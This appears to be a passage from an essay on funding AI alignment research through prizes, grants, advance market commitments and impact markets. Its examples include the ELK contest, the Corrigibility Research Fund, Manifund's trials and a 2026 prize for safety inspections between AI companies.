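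One possible component is a network tap, which copies the traffic between machines without interrupting it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on traffic inside a data center would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent to its upfront cost. A sponsor could specify the price, the speed and the share of traffic that a tap must capture, then test a prototype. Security is harder to specify, because the operator may try to evade the device. The sponsor would need skilled attackers to look for weaknesses, much as the ELK judges looked for counterexamples, but a failed attack would not prove the device secure.

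### Chen's reply

Austin Chen, a founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, commented on the forum version of *AI safety prizes* that advocates underestimate the work of finding entrants. He said organisers have to approach good candidates, make it easy to take part, ask for expressions of interest and give fast feedback. He thought a large prize pool mattered much less. In his view, the book review contest on Scott Alexander's blog was very good at finding writers, while Open Philanthropy's much larger prizes for new causes and for criticism were less successful.

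Past alignment prizes partly support Chen. ALTER's $50,000 prize drew one entry, while the ELK contest, which offered feedback on rough outlines, drew 197. But the AI Alignment Prize also offered feedback, and participation still fell. Also, a book review takes days to write, while a theorem may take months to prove, so money probably matters more to theorists than to reviewers.

Chen was more pessimistic about essay prizes than he had been in the Future Fund's time, but he liked ambitious prizes and especially commitments to buy a product. He also wanted a "Nobel prize for AI safety", in which a trusted panel would choose the best work each year and the main reward would be prestige. Another reader pointed out that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

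### Five ways to fail

Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, lists five problems that any of these proposals would have to overcome. The expected reward may be too small, and entrants may be unable to take the risk or may lack the money to start. Sponsors often think they have explained what they want when they haven't, and judges may not evaluate good work as expected.

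| Problem | Contest on open questions | Grand prize for solving alignment | Hardware prize | Annual award for past work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward too small | Unlikely at tens of millions, if the question is tractable | Likely for most people, whose chance is close to zero | Avoidable, since companies can estimate their costs | Likely unless awards are large and regular |
| Too risky for entrants | Yes, for individuals | Yes, and years may pass before anyone wins | Less so for companies with several products | Less so for people who would do the work anyway |
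| No money to start | Yes, without a grant | Yes, without a grant | Investors may help | Yes, without a salary |
| Unclear request | Depends on the question | Severe | Mild, apart from security | Researchers must guess the panel's taste |
| Unexpected judging | Mild for engineering, worse for theory | Severe | Mild if the sponsor publishes the tests | Common, since a panel ranks unlike things |

A larger prize does little to offset the risk of trying for it. The cautious researcher from the earlier example has $100,000 in savings and would have to spend $50,000 on an attempt. For this researcher, a $1 million prize is worth trying for only if the chance of winning is at least 23 percent. Raising the prize to $1 billion lowers that minimum only to 7 percent, while someone indifferent to risk would try for the same prize with a chance of one in 20,000. If the sponsor instead keeps the prize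 at $1 million and pays $45,000 of the costs in advance, a 2 percent chance is enough.

Investors could carry the risk instead. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, a 2026 entry in an essay contest, proposes billions of dollars in prizes and predicts that investors would back promising teams in return for a share of the company. This would suit hardware firms better than theorists, because anyone investing in a theorist would have to judge a proof strategy.

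The essay also gives an example of unclear judging harming a large contest. The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs some of the best-known innovation prizes, changed the rules of one competition partway through, and many teams dropped out. It awarded no grand prize after the finals. Several teams were furious because they had met the objective criteria but failed the judges' subjective assessment.

To avoid this, the essay proposes spending a few million dollars on choosing the targets. Funders would first hold a contest for ideas about which outcomes to reward. Experts would then value the best ideas, perhaps by dividing play money among them. Lawyers and economists would work out whether a prize for each was practical. A reader objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that AI systems may already be able to work on the ones that do. The author replied that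 AI is worst at problems with an explicit goal and no known route to it. However, an OpenAI model disproved the Alignment Research Center's conjecture about beating random sampling, which was a problem of that kind.

A sponsor that counts only its own time will also greatly underestimate the work that goes into a contest, much of it by people who lose. In a comment on Wildeford's notes, Erich Grunewald estimated that the 143 entries to Open Philanthropy's contest for new causes took 27 hours each to write and 1.4 hours to judge, or about two years of full-time work in total, 95 percent of it by entrants. Others replied that two years was reasonable for so many different perspectives.

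### Mixing grants and prizes

Combining payment before and after the result can partly remedy several of these problems. Delaney suggests prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, if the researchers share them. Suppose a sponsor offers $1 million for a theorem and sets aside $200,000 for useful lemmas. When a team proves and publishes a lemma and an expert confirms that it is new and useful, the sponsor pays, and every other team can build on it. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, this might have spared several teams from building the same set of inputs. But the expert has to decide which lemmas are useful before anyone has proved the theorem, and a lemma may turn out not to help.

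To help entrants without savings, Wildeford proposes assessing them in advance as well as possible and giving the promising ones money to start. Mistaken choices then do less harm than in an ordinary grant program, because people the sponsor turned down can still enter and win.

With an advance market commitment, a sponsor promises to buy or subsidise a product that doesn't exist yet. The sponsor specifies the product, the price and the quantity, and companies develop it at their own expense. The sponsor pays once independent testers confirm that a product meets the specification and customers order it. Donors committed $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. *Pulling on AI safety with money* estimates that the planning cost $1 million to $2 million, about 0.1 percent of that sum.

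Such a commitment could work for thousands of network taps, but it is a poor fit for theory. Once someone has published a theorem, everybody can use it, so there is nothing to order in bulk.

Payment for past work needs no specification. One reader of Delaney's essay proposed a $1 billion "Rolling Hindsight" prize to reward whoever had most helped things go well in each of ten years. Juries would reconsider each year's work once a year for the next ten years and award $10 million each time. An idea that looked useless at first could win later, which would suit agent foundations, where the value of a theorem may take years to become clear. Researchers would have to trust juries that nobody had appointed yet, and the reader recognised that the scheme depended on who was chosen for them.

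### What funders have tried

The Long-Term Future Fund gave $72,000 in July 2022 for a research and networking retreat for the winners of the ELK contest, according to *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants (Bergal, 2023). This was about a quarter of what the Alignment Research Center had paid in prizes. The fund could rely on the contest to identify promising people instead of assessing them from scratch.

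*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 that year for research on AI systems that accept correction, roughly half for grants and half for prizes. Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research, provided money to start the fund, and Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, manages it as a volunteer. Grants were meant to start projects, and prizes could support them further once the work had proved good. Nobody has to apply for a prize, because Harms looks for good work and accepts suggestions.

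More than 100 people applied in the first grant round, asking for about $2.5 million. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* lists eight awards totaling $132,000. One gave Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu $20,000 for an eight-week project to formalise corrigibility and check their proofs in Lean, though Harms was unsure they would make progress. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms describes reading every application and then giving each to a separate copy of Claude Opus 5 for another assessment. This is close to the AI help Delaney hoped for, but it hasn't yet reduced the number of applications the human judge reads.

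The fund awarded $27,000 in prizes in July and another $48,000 on 30 September. Harms (2026) explains in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* that the money went to about two dozen researchers and that one person's opinion decided the amounts. Harms deliberately passed over Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares, Wentworth and other already well-established researchers. The average was about $3,000 per researcher, which is too little to plan a project around. Harms hoped to award more than $60,000 in December, and wants future prizes to be large and predictable enough for people to aim for.

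Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a 2025 paper on designing goals that let an AI system accept changes to them. The fund didn't exist when Hudson wrote the paper, so it can't have been the reason for writing it. The prize may encourage other people to write similar papers if they believe the fund will last and Harms will like their work. The prize depended on Harms's opinion of the paper, which had also helped Hudson's new research group get one of the $20,000 grants.

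Other funders reward people for choosing good projects rather than for doing the research. Lightcone Commons is a platform launched in July 2026. Its operators expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Selected grantors can fund a project immediately from a budget provided by a donor. If the next round allocates money to that project, that money first repays the grantor, up to the amount they gave, and they can use it again. Donors may also enlarge the budgets of grantors who chose well. Researchers get money sooner this way, but the later funding decision may depend on a project's promise, before there are any results.

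Impact markets also let early backers profit. If a backer gives a researcher $20,000 for half of any future award, and a panel later values the work at $100,000, the researcher and the backer receive $50,000 each. Manifund set out to build such a market and ran a small trial with Scott Alexander for forecasting projects. *What happened to impact markets*, an account by Manifund's founder, concludes that the idea isn't worth the complication on a small scale. After the first investments, the organisers had nothing to do for six months while they waited for results. The founder still thinks impact markets are the best system for coordinating large-scale philanthropy, but suggests that many projects could form companies and sell ordinary shares instead.

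Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what an early backer might have earned. Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops in neural networks during training, raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. In 2026, it merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If Timaeus deserves credit for 20 percent of that grant, the 2023 funding would be worth 53 times its original value, and Manifund's share would be worth $7.6 million.

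The result depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which Manifund chose as a conservative guess. At 5 percent, the share would be worth $1.9 million. The calculation also assumes that a large grant proves the earlier research was valuable, but the grant was a bet on future work. An early backer could earn a large sum by predicting what Coefficient Giving would fund, even if Timaeus never solved an alignment problem.

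The multimillion-dollar prize that funders did announce in 2026 is unrelated to theory. Yang (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet DoNews in October that an organisation called SFC was offering $5 million to $20 million to nongovernmental groups that get leading AI companies to help inspect one another's safety before releasing new systems. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has funded AI safety for years, promised at least $5 million. An independent auditor would lead each inspection, and a rival company would supply experts and computing power. Checking that an inspection was thorough is much harder than checking that it took place, which is easy.
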